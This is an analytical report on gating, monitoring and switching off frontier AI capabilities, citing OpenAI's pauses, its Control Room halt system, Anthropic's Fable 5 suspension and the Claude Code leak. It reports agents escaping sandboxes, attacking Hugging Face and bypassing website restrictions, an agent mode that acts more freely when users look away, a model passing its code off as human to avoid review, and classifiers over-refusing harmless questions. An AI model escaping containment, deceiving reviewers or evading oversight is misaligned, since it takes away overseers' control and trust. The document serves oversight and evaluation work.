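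During the research stage, OpenAI runs the model in isolated environments. Once staff begin using it, the model runs outside them and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI considers a large change in risk. Before giving staff access, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves. The company also installs the cyber and biology classifiers in the same configuration the public will get. Before public release, it runs more tests, examines any alerts from the period of staff use and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers.

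The review before staff use is the more unusual of the two, because customers can't see any change at that point. It addresses a problem described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which reports that limited use by staff exposed new kinds of failure in a long-running model that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Passing a review is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of failures nobody has thought to test for.

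The reviewers are mostly insiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of its rules on dangerous capabilities, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under the November arrangement, the group may check decisions at each stage, and a board committee still oversees them. The September guidelines for training are stricter on this point, calling for several senior reviewers who can each veto a run. They would also hold the managers in charge accountable through their performance reviews. The same vetoes would make sense for decisions to allow staff use and to release.

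A review held only when a model moves between stages would not have caught either of the 2025 Grok failures, because Grok was already public when its instructions changed. Moving a classifier's boundary or approving another group of users may also leave a model in the same stage. Such changes need the controls on individual switches, regardless of what the law requires when a company makes them.

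### What the controls cost in speed

Apart from Facebook's ten minutes, the delays below are rough estimates.

| Control | Delay when opening the gate wider | Delay when closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and expiry date | A few minutes to fill in, and again at each renewal | None |
| Two approvals | Minutes if the second person is on duty, a day or more otherwise | None, if one person can close the gate |
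| Log | Seconds, or days if outsiders may comment first | Seconds |
| Staged spread | About ten minutes at Facebook for ordinary settings; days or weeks for misuse to show | A minute or so to try the change on one server |
| Alarms | None, apart from false alarms | None; a good alarm closes the gate sooner |
| Review between stages | Days or weeks | None |

Alarms take little time but can use a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. That system checks for far more than a wrongly opened gate and, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), covers most uses of the company's models, including every internal use that involves tools. An alarm that only compared two lists of accounts would use almost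 no computing power.

It is usually worth taking a minute to test a change meant to shut off a capability before applying it everywhere. Knight's engineers thought they were undoing the damage when they removed the new code from seven servers. If they had tried this on one server first, they would probably have seen that they were wrong.

Applying all of this to every flag would be a mistake. Suppose a company has 400 flags, changes each one five times a year, and has two people spend half an hour apiece on every approval. That comes to 2,000 hours of work a year, and staff would soon start approving changes unread or look for a way around the process. If only ten of the flags control dangerous capabilities, approvals for those ten take 50 hours. Deciding which ten is difficult because a flag that looks harmless can activate dangerous code, as happened at Knight, where staff presumably thought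 the flag controlled a new service for small investors.

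## Switching a capability off again

A company that calls a release reversible may mean that it can withdraw access, return the system to its earlier state, or undo the harm. For the shop's new search, these usually amount to the same thing. An engineer sets the toggle to "no", the old search comes back, and the shop has lost a few hours of sales. But suppose the new search has been saving customers' favorites in a format the old one can't read. The toggle would still end access to the new search within seconds, but the old search would come back broken.

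Switching off a dangerous AI capability leaves more harm in place than switching off an ordinary software feature. A company can cut off a model that has been writing exploits and reinstall last month's version, but the exploits will still work.

### How much happens before the switch

A switch does nothing until somebody knows there is a problem and decides to use it. The harm done by then is roughly

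misuses per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to propagate),

where propagating means getting the new setting to every server. Suppose people misuse a model 20 times an hour. The company takes 48 hours to notice and 6 to decide, and the switch itself takes 35 seconds. That gives 20 × (48 + 6 + 0.01), or about 1,080 misuses.

| Improvement | Misuses before shutdown | Misuses prevented |
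|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 | |
| The switch works instantly | 1,080 | 0.2 |
| The company decides in 30 minutes | 970 | 110 |
| The company notices in 24 hours | 600 | 480 |

An instant switch would prevent a fifth of one misuse. Money spent on better monitoring would do far more.

The formula assumes a steady rate of misuse, but the rate may rise if people who find a way past a gate tell others. If misuse starts at 20 an hour and doubles every 12 hours, about 7,500 misuses occur in the same period. About 2,300 of them occur during the six hours spent deciding, because misuse has become more frequent by then. The final 35 seconds still add only four or five.

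The speed of the switch matters more when the misuse is automated and a monitor catches it at once. If an AI agent takes ten harmful actions a second and the alarm goes off after five seconds, the agent has already taken 50 actions, and a switch that needs 35 seconds to take effect allows 350 more.

Companies can decide faster if they settle most of the decision in advance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out such a rule for research. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

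### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI wrote that rule after a serious detection failure. In July 2026 thousands of its agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing models, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An internal service that the agents were using to exchange messages and reach the internet broke down on July 4, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. But *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the discovery of the attack on Hugging Face to July 20, and when detection takes that long, the speed of switching a capability off makes little difference.

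The company then stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

The second pause followed an incident with a quite different timeline. On September 20, an agent working on a search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Nearly 90 percent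 of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert, so a reliable automatic shutdown would have made the delay much shorter.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It said in advance that it would resume only after proving that it had closed the gap and after its own testers had attacked the system again.

A developer may also pause work because of an earlier promise. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to "halt further development" of a model at the highest risk level, Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, the company determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused many Astra jobs but continued others under its strictest controls. This may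 be consistent with the promise, since OpenAI decides for itself which safeguards are adequate, but it was not the complete halt that some might have expected.

### The 35-second halt

By November, OpenAI had a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the number of a job that should stop. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the servers check whether it still has permission. In simplified form:

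```
function next_output(job):
    if Control Room does not respond:     refuse
    if job is on the stop list:           refuse
    return the model's output
```

The delay arises because the servers temporarily store recent permission checks and may briefly rely on an old one. OpenAI is working to remove the delay. The check takes place where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

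The first line of the rule makes the system "fail closed", which means the models stop if Control Room breaks down or if someone turns it off or tampers with it. This is the right choice for research on dangerous models, though one faulty server program could halt every experiment in the company. A public service has more to lose from a false stop, but it can fail closed more gently by sending all users to a weaker model.

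The 35 seconds don't include detection or deliberation. Under OpenAI's August targets, a job could run for 30 minutes before an alert and 30 more while people examined it, so the switch would account for about 1 percent of the total. Control Room can avoid the second half hour when the monitoring system rates the risk high enough to pause a job without human review. The figure also doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because Control Room covers research and OpenAI's public services have their own procedures for taking a model down.

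### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an export-control order to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood the reason to be the bypass that Amazon researchers had reported.

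The order took effect immediately, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so that evening it withdrew both models from everyone, although the order didn't call for a general shutdown. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

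On June 26 the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services was to follow. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

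### A switch needs something to check

Anthropic had a fast switch, and it worked. What it lacked was a way to aim it. The shop could limit its new search to New Zealand because it stored each customer's country. The Commerce Department's order needed a rule more like this:

```
if user.nationality is foreign:     block
if user.nationality is unknown:     block
```

A switch can select users only by attributes that its operator can verify. Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities, so the second line blocked all of them. If it had let users of unknown nationality through, it would have blocked almost nobody and broken the order.

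Blocking users by location would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Checking users' passports would have taken far longer than an evening and would still have missed much of the traffic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, points out that many requests come from companies' internal tools and autonomous agents rather than from a logged-in person. A single business account may serve thousands of employees and customers of many nationalities. The firm advised its clients to trace every program that might call the suspended models, including through fallback rules and other suppliers.

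The partial return of Mythos 5 relied on a usable attribute, because a server can instantly check an account against a list of approved organizations. A company that wants to avoid another total shutdown should work out which groups it might have to exclude and collect the information needed to identify them before an emergency. Collecting this information reduces users' privacy. It makes little sense to hold identity documents for hundreds of millions of people in case a government asks for a nationality filter, but it is reasonable to hold them for a few thousand accounts with access to a model's ability to write exploits.

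Anthropic could probably also have restricted Fable 5 by subject, sending nearly all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it studied the bypass. This would have dealt with the reported danger and left Fable 5 available for everything else. But it wouldn't have satisfied an order about who could use the models, whatever they used them for.

### Whether the order was justified

The government says it had a credible warning and that Anthropic would not cooperate. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls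 were a last resort after hours of "begging". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) oppose the policy in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, but they accept that a model of this class with failed safeguards could give an attacker real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government. It argued that no leading developer could release anything if regulators recalled a model for every narrow bypass, because nobody knows how to build safeguards without such gaps. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

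The legal basis is also open to question. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. He finds this plausible on its face. But a hosted model's weights never leave the company's servers, and it is unclear whether using software remotely counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

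A short stop was defensible given what officials knew that Friday. They had a report of a bypass and couldn't be sure how much else it would unlock, and the longer a real bypass stays open, the more people learn about it. The case for a nineteen-day stop is much weaker. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could do the same work, so little of the danger was specific to Fable 5. Nationality was also a poor guide to the risk, since an American criminal could have used the bypass just as well. And Mythos 5 had gone to selected partners with its cyber safeguards already lifted, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave those partners nothing new.

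Officials may have had another aim. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which one official said the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks. If that was the aim, no repair to the classifier could have met it. An order to switch something off should state what would allow it back on, as OpenAI did in September. The Atlantic Council proposes that such emergency orders require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and lapse after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The time limit wouldn't have shortened this suspension, but the written finding would have given Anthropic a specific claim to contest.

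The shutdown also sent customers looking for models that nobody could take away. The day after the order, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and the Japanese lab Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. Zhipu must have built its model earlier, so the order can only have influenced when it was released and how it was marketed. The shutdown still reduces safety if customers move from a model with access controls and an off switch to one with neither.

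### Returning to an earlier version

When a developer restores access to a model, the system may differ from the one it switched off. Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier that interrupted more harmless programming, and Mythos 5 came back to a smaller group. Anthropic couldn't reinstall the June classifier to please its customers, because the reported bypass would have worked again. OpenAI won't resume training the model that escaped its sandbox in September. The company plans a new run with changes meant to make the model behave better.

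OpenAI's best-known rollback came closer to returning a model to its earlier state. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished installing the update on a Friday and recognized the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

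OpenAI could roll back the model because it still had the old weights. Replacing the model took a full day, about a quarter of the time from the end of the rollout to the end of the rollback, so the time to propagate can matter. The prompt served as a stopgap during the replacement. A company that may need to withdraw a dangerous model should keep the previous one ready to run, with enough computers to serve all its users.

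Early trials of the update had shown few signs of a problem. A small group of users had seemed to like it, as people often like flattery, though some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. The rollback could not undo what the model had told people during the few days it was live.

Users can resist having a capability switched off, as OpenAI later found with the same model. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users were furious, and some described losing a friend. Within a day Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it returned within about a week. Outside developers could still use it in their own programs throughout. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after two weeks' notice, when only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given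 day.

No emergency had forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, so it lost little by giving way. The same pressure would be more troubling if the company had found a dangerous fault. People build habits, products and businesses around a model, so withdrawing it gets harder with each month of use. Security firms that come to depend on exploit writing will have contracts to fulfill when somebody proposes turning it off. An expiry date on each permission helps a little, because customers then know from the start that access may end.

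### What no switch recovers

| Already outside | Why switching off doesn't reach it | What may still help |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Users have read or saved them | Stored conversations, which can show who received what |
| Exploits | The flaw is in somebody else's software | Repairing the software and getting people to install the repair |
| Distilled copies | Another developer has trained a model on the answers and runs it on its own machines | Catching the collection of answers before it is complete |
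| Downloaded weights | Anyone who has them can run the model alone | Very little |

The shutdown formula can mislead because it counts every misuse equally. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while someone making a distilled copy needs many answers but may collect them all before anyone acts. If a competitor needs a million answers and collects 50,000 an hour, it has them all in 20 hours, long before a shutdown at 54 hours. The copy may be weaker than the original, but it lacks the original's classifiers.

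Some of this damage can be limited afterwards. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search past activity for cyberattacks, distillation and work on biological weapons, and 日本時事新聞 notes that this lets OpenAI combine evidence from several accounts. A conversation that looks harmless alone may contain one of 10,000 similar requests from related accounts.

Recovering from an incident often depends on a control that someone else holds. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access key for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The owner of such a key can cancel it, which makes the published copy useless. OpenAI's agents also leaked private images from ChatGPT users, which can't be cancelled in this way.

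Other people can use their own switches only if they know they need to. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. TechSpot reports that the authorities learned of the breach only in September, so for about three months they presumably didn't know that their restrictions needed fixing.

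## Finding out what is deployed but switched off

When an AI company has installed a capability and switched it off, outsiders are in much the same position as the Australian authorities. They can't test the capability, prepare for it or object to it until they learn it exists, and even then they may have no way to use it. How much they can see varies a lot between cases.

| What is switched off or withheld | Developer | Government testers | Vetted partners | Independent evaluators | Public |
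|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased functions of Claude Code, before March 2026 | Full use | No known access | No known access | No known access | Nothing |
| Fable 5's restricted cyber ability | Full use | The UK AI Security Institute tested it | Full use | By invitation | Fable 5 behind its gate |
| GPT-4o's image generation, May 2024 to March 2025 | Full use | No known access | No known access | By invitation | Sample pictures |
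| The identity of a model tested under a false name | Known | Usually unknown | Usually unknown | Usually unknown | They can use the model but don't know whose it is |
| Models used only inside a lab | Full use | Sometimes | Sometimes | By invitation | Whatever the developer publishes |

### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. Customers install it on their own computers, and it sends their requests to a Claude model. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the file pointed to an archive of the program's full source code, nearly 2,000 files. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the file and published the code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, in the newsletter The Batch, other people had copied it more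 than 40,000 times before Anthropic took it down. The company called the leak a packaging mistake caused by human error and said it exposed no customer data.

The code contained dozens of flags for features that appeared finished but that Anthropic hadn't released. The largest was Kairos, an agent that runs in the background. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, a chapter of an online book about the code, counts 154 references to its flag across at least 15 files. A related check detected whether the user had switched away from the program's window. If they had and the "proactive" mode was active, the agent could go ahead with waiting tasks by itself. An agent that acts more independently when the user isn't watching deserves some outside scrutiny, but outsiders learned only from the leak that Anthropic was building one.

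Customers' copies did not contain the Kairos code, however, because Anthropic had put it behind one of Bun's build-time flags. The leaked archive held the code as engineers had written it, with both branches, so readers could study functions that their own copies lacked. *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands*, another outside analysis, points out that customers couldn't recover these functions by changing the setting that marks an employee's version, because Bun had already resolved that check during the build. Someone could have built a new program from the leaked source with the flags on, though anything that relied on Anthropic's servers might still have failed.

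Reports of the leak give very different numbers of flags because they count different things:

| Count | What it covers | Is the code on the customer's computer when the check fails? |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Build-time flags, perhaps only those around finished functions | No |
| 89 | All build-time flags | No |
| At least 291 | Places in the code that check whether the version is for Anthropic's staff | No |
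| At least 500 | Run-time flags that Anthropic sets from a server | Yes |

daily.dev's *Inside Claude Code's leaked source* gives the figure of 44, and *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* gives 89. The difference may come from how finished a function had to be to count. Forty-two of the 89 flags appear only once or twice in the code, which suggests they are prototypes or simple settings, and leaving them out gives 47, close to 44. Some of the 89 don't control a feature that a customer would recognize, including two that only detect which version of a basic system library the computer has.

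The last two counts, from *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight*, are less reliable. Five of the eight build-time flags that the article gives as a sample, including HEARTH and NOTEBOOK, are missing from the full list of 89. Its estimate that outsiders couldn't see 30 to 40 percent of the program's functions may also be unreliable.

A flag in the source code doesn't prove that a function is off. *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands* sorts 15 of the build-time flags by availability and lists four as on in the public version. Axios notes that Anthropic had already rolled out remote control of Claude Code, one of the functions behind flags.

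The run-time flags got less attention than Kairos, but they matter more to anyone looking for dormant capabilities because Anthropic can use them to turn on code remotely. They also make the product harder to test. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that turning off usage reporting also stops the program from evaluating these flags, which can make remote control unavailable. An evaluator who turns off reporting to protect private test material may therefore be testing a program with fewer functions than most customers have.

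### Measuring Fable 5 from outside

A hosted model has nothing comparable to leak in a routine update, so outsiders have to learn about the model by sending it questions. Independent evaluators use fixed sets of tests so that they can compare models from different companies. They could reach Fable 5 only through its gate, so each had to decide how to score questions that the classifiers blocked.

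Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch, with Anthropic's support, and let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 couldn't. Opus 4.8 answered about 8 percent of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and most of them were science questions. The rate was 9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 2 percent on a test of office work. Fable 5 came first in the index with 64.9, a score that includes Opus 4.8's answers.

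Another evaluator, Vals AI, published scores both ways. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that it used the fallback because the model refused so many questions related to biology and cybersecurity. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the score with fallback was 93.18 percent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also in The Batch, reports that it dropped to 55.56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The two scores reveal more together than either does alone:

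score with fallback = a + b = 93.18

score with refusals as failures = a = 55.56

Here a is the percentage of questions that Fable 5 answered correctly, and b is the percentage that it refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. So b is 37.62, and the gate must have blocked at least 37.62 percent of the questions. It can't have blocked more than 44.44 percent, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.56 percent correctly. Fable 5 was therefore right on between 89 and 100 percent of the questions that got through. Someone who saw only the lower score would conclude that the model was poor at science, and they couldn't tell from the higher score alone that an older model had earned about two-fifths of it.

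A gate can block most of a subject and barely change a model's overall ranking. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, which combines tests of economically useful work, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent.

Long tasks caused a different problem, because the model could change partway through. Agents' Last Exam, which Snorkel AI helps to fund and Berkeley researchers co-lead, tests AI agents on long professional tasks. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of them. They ran it in Claude Code, which could switch to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with work that Opus 4.8 had finished.

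The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The combined rate was 22.0 percent, but it should have been about 21 percent if 35 percent of the tasks went to Opus 4.8, so the published numbers probably don't all cover the same set of tasks.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because two sensible rules conflicted. ARC Prize requires every provider to agree not to retain its semi-private questions, because they would no longer be new to a model that had trained on them, and Anthropic retained Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. ARC Prize later put "Fable-class" models at around 20 percent on its newest puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The record before Opus 5 was reported as 7.8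 percent, so the Fable figure apparently didn't count as an official score.

### A score for one week's gate

Results also went out of date when Anthropic changed the classifiers. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, repeated its software engineering test after Fable 5 returned in July. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8 percent, about 10 points lower than in June, and attributes the drop to the new cybersecurity classifier. Nearly all of the drop came from diagnosing faults from the records of a running system, where the score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent, apparently because the classifier had difficulty distinguishing debugging from attacking. The score for building connections between programs fell by only 2 points, and results on a separate test of office-style work were unchanged.

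A person with modest resources and no special access can find out which questions such a gate blocks. The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the model on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The gate blocked 43. It blocked all 15 on high school biology, including one about why tall giraffes survive, compared with 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none on computer security, probably because those questions asked about concepts and involved no code. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, and according to the write-up, Anthropic could change the classifier at any time.

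Evaluators have since adapted to fallback. The UK AI Security Institute's test software now lets a tester name which models answer after a block. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports two scores for the September model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. The model scored 85.02 percent with fallback and 79.03 percent when tasks that needed fallback counted as failures. The fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks, and the 6-point difference means that 16 of those 23 succeeded.

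A customer can learn a good deal about Fable 5 as a product from these measurements, but much less about the gated ability. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, but an evaluator with an ordinary account can't check that. Until June 10, such an evaluator also faced an invisible restriction.

### The limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 notified users when it blocked a question about biology, but its safeguards for requests about building advanced AI models were originally hidden. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the first version of the system card, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken an answer: changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal activity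 to shift its behavior (a steering vector), and training a small set of extra weights.

Anthropic expected the restriction, which also covered AI chip design, to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. It argued that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing those terms technically would avoid helping the developers most willing to ignore them.

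Critics objected within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a single paragraph "buried" in a 319-page document, and reports that the protesters included safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, pointed out that Anthropic still let its own staff use the model for frontier AI research, an ability that was dormant for everyone else.

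Anthropic apologized on June 10, the day after the launch, and said it would make the limits visible. It amended the system card on June 11. Flagged requests about AI development would now go to an Opus model, as blocked biology questions already did. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

A hidden limit is harder for a determined rival to evade, because a rival who sees a block knows to reword the request and try again. But hiding the limit also harms everyone who relies on the answers. A researcher who doesn't know that an answer was weakened may build an experiment on it, when a refusal would have let them switch to another tool.

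The damage to evaluation would have been worse. In a test of how well Fable 5 could speed up AI research, one of the abilities safety researchers most want to track, many tasks would have triggered the hidden safeguards, and the evaluator would have reported a low score as the model's real limit. A broader set of tests wouldn't have exposed the cause, because the safeguards would have affected only about three in 10,000 ordinary requests, and the affected answers would have looked like ordinary weak ones.

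Outsiders knew about the restriction because Anthropic, to its credit, disclosed it. Since outsiders depend on such disclosures, they can't say with much confidence whether other developers have similar undisclosed restrictions.

### Pictures that GPT-4o couldn't yet draw

OpenAI disclosed a dormant capability much more openly in May 2024. When it announced GPT-4o, it described a single model that could take in and produce text, sound and images, and it published sample pictures. But ChatGPT users couldn't make pictures with GPT-4o, and a separate model, DALL·E 3, handled their requests. OpenAI turned on GPT-4o's own image generation in March 2025 and published an addendum to the model's system card at the same time.

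People therefore knew about the ability for ten months, but almost nobody could test it. OpenAI's announcement gave artists, election officials and people who worry about faked photographs time to prepare for better pictures. They still couldn't find out how realistic the images would be, or how well the filters would work, until millions of people had access.

The public also couldn't tell whether the ability was dormant or absent in the model they were using. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times during those months, and the version that answered text questions in 2024 may have needed further training before it could draw well. As with Chameleon, someone with the weights could have investigated this, but OpenAI never published them.

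### Models under false names

GPT-4o had already appeared in public under another name. In the weeks before the announcement, a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" and then two others with similar joke names showed up on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On launch day, OpenAI confirmed that one of these models was a version of GPT-4o.

This lets outsiders use a model without the information they need to interpret what they find. It does make comparisons fairer, since people who don't know who made a model can't favor a famous company. But a tester who found a dangerous ability wouldn't know which developer to tell, which safeguards were running, or whether the company planned to release that version. Meta caused similar confusion in April 2025, when a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation ranked second on the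 same site, but the weights Meta published were for a different version.

The practice continues. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), who test models on tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, wrote in September that they could now name a "stealth model" from their previous round. Readers of that round had seen a score they couldn't connect to any product.

The Claude Code leak exposed a tool that could make such tests harder to notice. *Inside Claude Code* describes an "undercover mode", in which the agent contributes code to public projects without leaving a signature. The article suggests that Anthropic might use it to test unannounced models. If so, the maintainers of those projects would be helping to test a model without knowing it.

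### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's staff often use a model for weeks or months before customers do, and some models never reach customers. The leaked files mentioned an unreleased model called Numbat and a version of Claude with the code name Capybara. They also showed that, in testing, the eighth version of Capybara made false or exaggerated claims around 30 percent of the time, up from 16.7 percent in an earlier version. Anthropic hadn't published this result, and outsiders learned of it only because of a packaging mistake. A worse score during development isn't alarming in itself, since the purpose of testing is to find such faults.

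Companies do publish some of what happens during internal use. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 draws on reports from a pilot period and on automated monitoring of it. Among the model's shortcomings, it lists a case in which the model tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. An outside evaluator would want to know about this behavior but would be unlikely to see it in a short session with a test account. It became public because Anthropic monitored its own systems over a long period and chose to report what it saw.

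Outsiders usually get this information when the model is released, if at all. Some laws now require reports on internal use, but a company that uses a model only internally faces no customer complaints about it and has no public rankings to explain. Such a model may still be more capable than any product on the market.

### Whether dormant capabilities get more testing or less

Developers can argue that a dangerous ability behind a gate gets more expert attention than an ordinary public feature. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic tested extensively whether the model could help with biological and chemical weapons when its safeguards were off. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models, tried to build catastrophic scenarios. In a separate trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three others had only the internet.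 The consultancy Deloitte ran its own panel of biodefense specialists. Anthropic also compared the model's ability to design RNA sequences with that of 57 leading specialists in that field. Companies don't test ordinary features this way, and there is no sign that anyone outside Anthropic tested Kairos.

This kind of work is also hard to do in public. A university can't release an unguarded model to see whether strangers make weapons with it. Even a large number of ordinary Fable 5 users wouldn't learn much about an ability the gate blocks.

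The owner of a dormant capability decides who tests it, on what and for how long. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5 itself and chose the outsiders who ran the rest. Those outsiders saw versions with training against harmful answers, versions without it, or both. Nobody outside the chosen group can rerun the tests behind the claim that Mythos 5 falls short of Anthropic's threshold for designing novel biological weapons, as anyone with a paid account could for a claim about the public model. Anthropic itself calls that judgment much less clear than it was for earlier models.

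Even extensive testing has gaps that a second team might question. The weapons specialists mostly worked with an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the final model to have similar abilities but didn't compare the two directly. It also noticed that the helpful-only version considered refusing, or doing worse than it could, on a small share of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, but thought this didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic may well be right, but a second team would need the same access to check.

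The two positions address different questions. Developers probably test the most feared abilities more thoroughly, while those abilities are switched off, than most companies test anything they release. But this applies only to abilities on a developer's list of dangers, and it is little evidence of how well developers test a background agent, an image generator or an ability that nobody expected. The Amazon bypass also showed that more testing by the developer doesn't replace testing that others can repeat.

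If a few independent groups could test models with the dangerous capabilities switched on, and were free to publish their findings, outsiders would get much of the information they now lack without everyone gaining access to those capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute already does part of this work, but one government body can't test every model and subject.

### What an evaluator should ask for

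An evaluator who agrees to test a gated model can ask the developer for the following:

1. **A list of what is off.** It should cover product functions as well as subjects, state who already has each one, and separate code that is absent from code that a server can turn on.
2. **Two accounts on the same weights,** one with the gate open and one with it closed. The evaluator should also buy an ordinary account without telling the developer. If the ordinary account gives different results from the closed one, the test doesn't describe what the public gets.
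3. **A label on every answer** that names the model that wrote it and any classifier that intervened. In a long task, the label should mark the point where one model replaced another.
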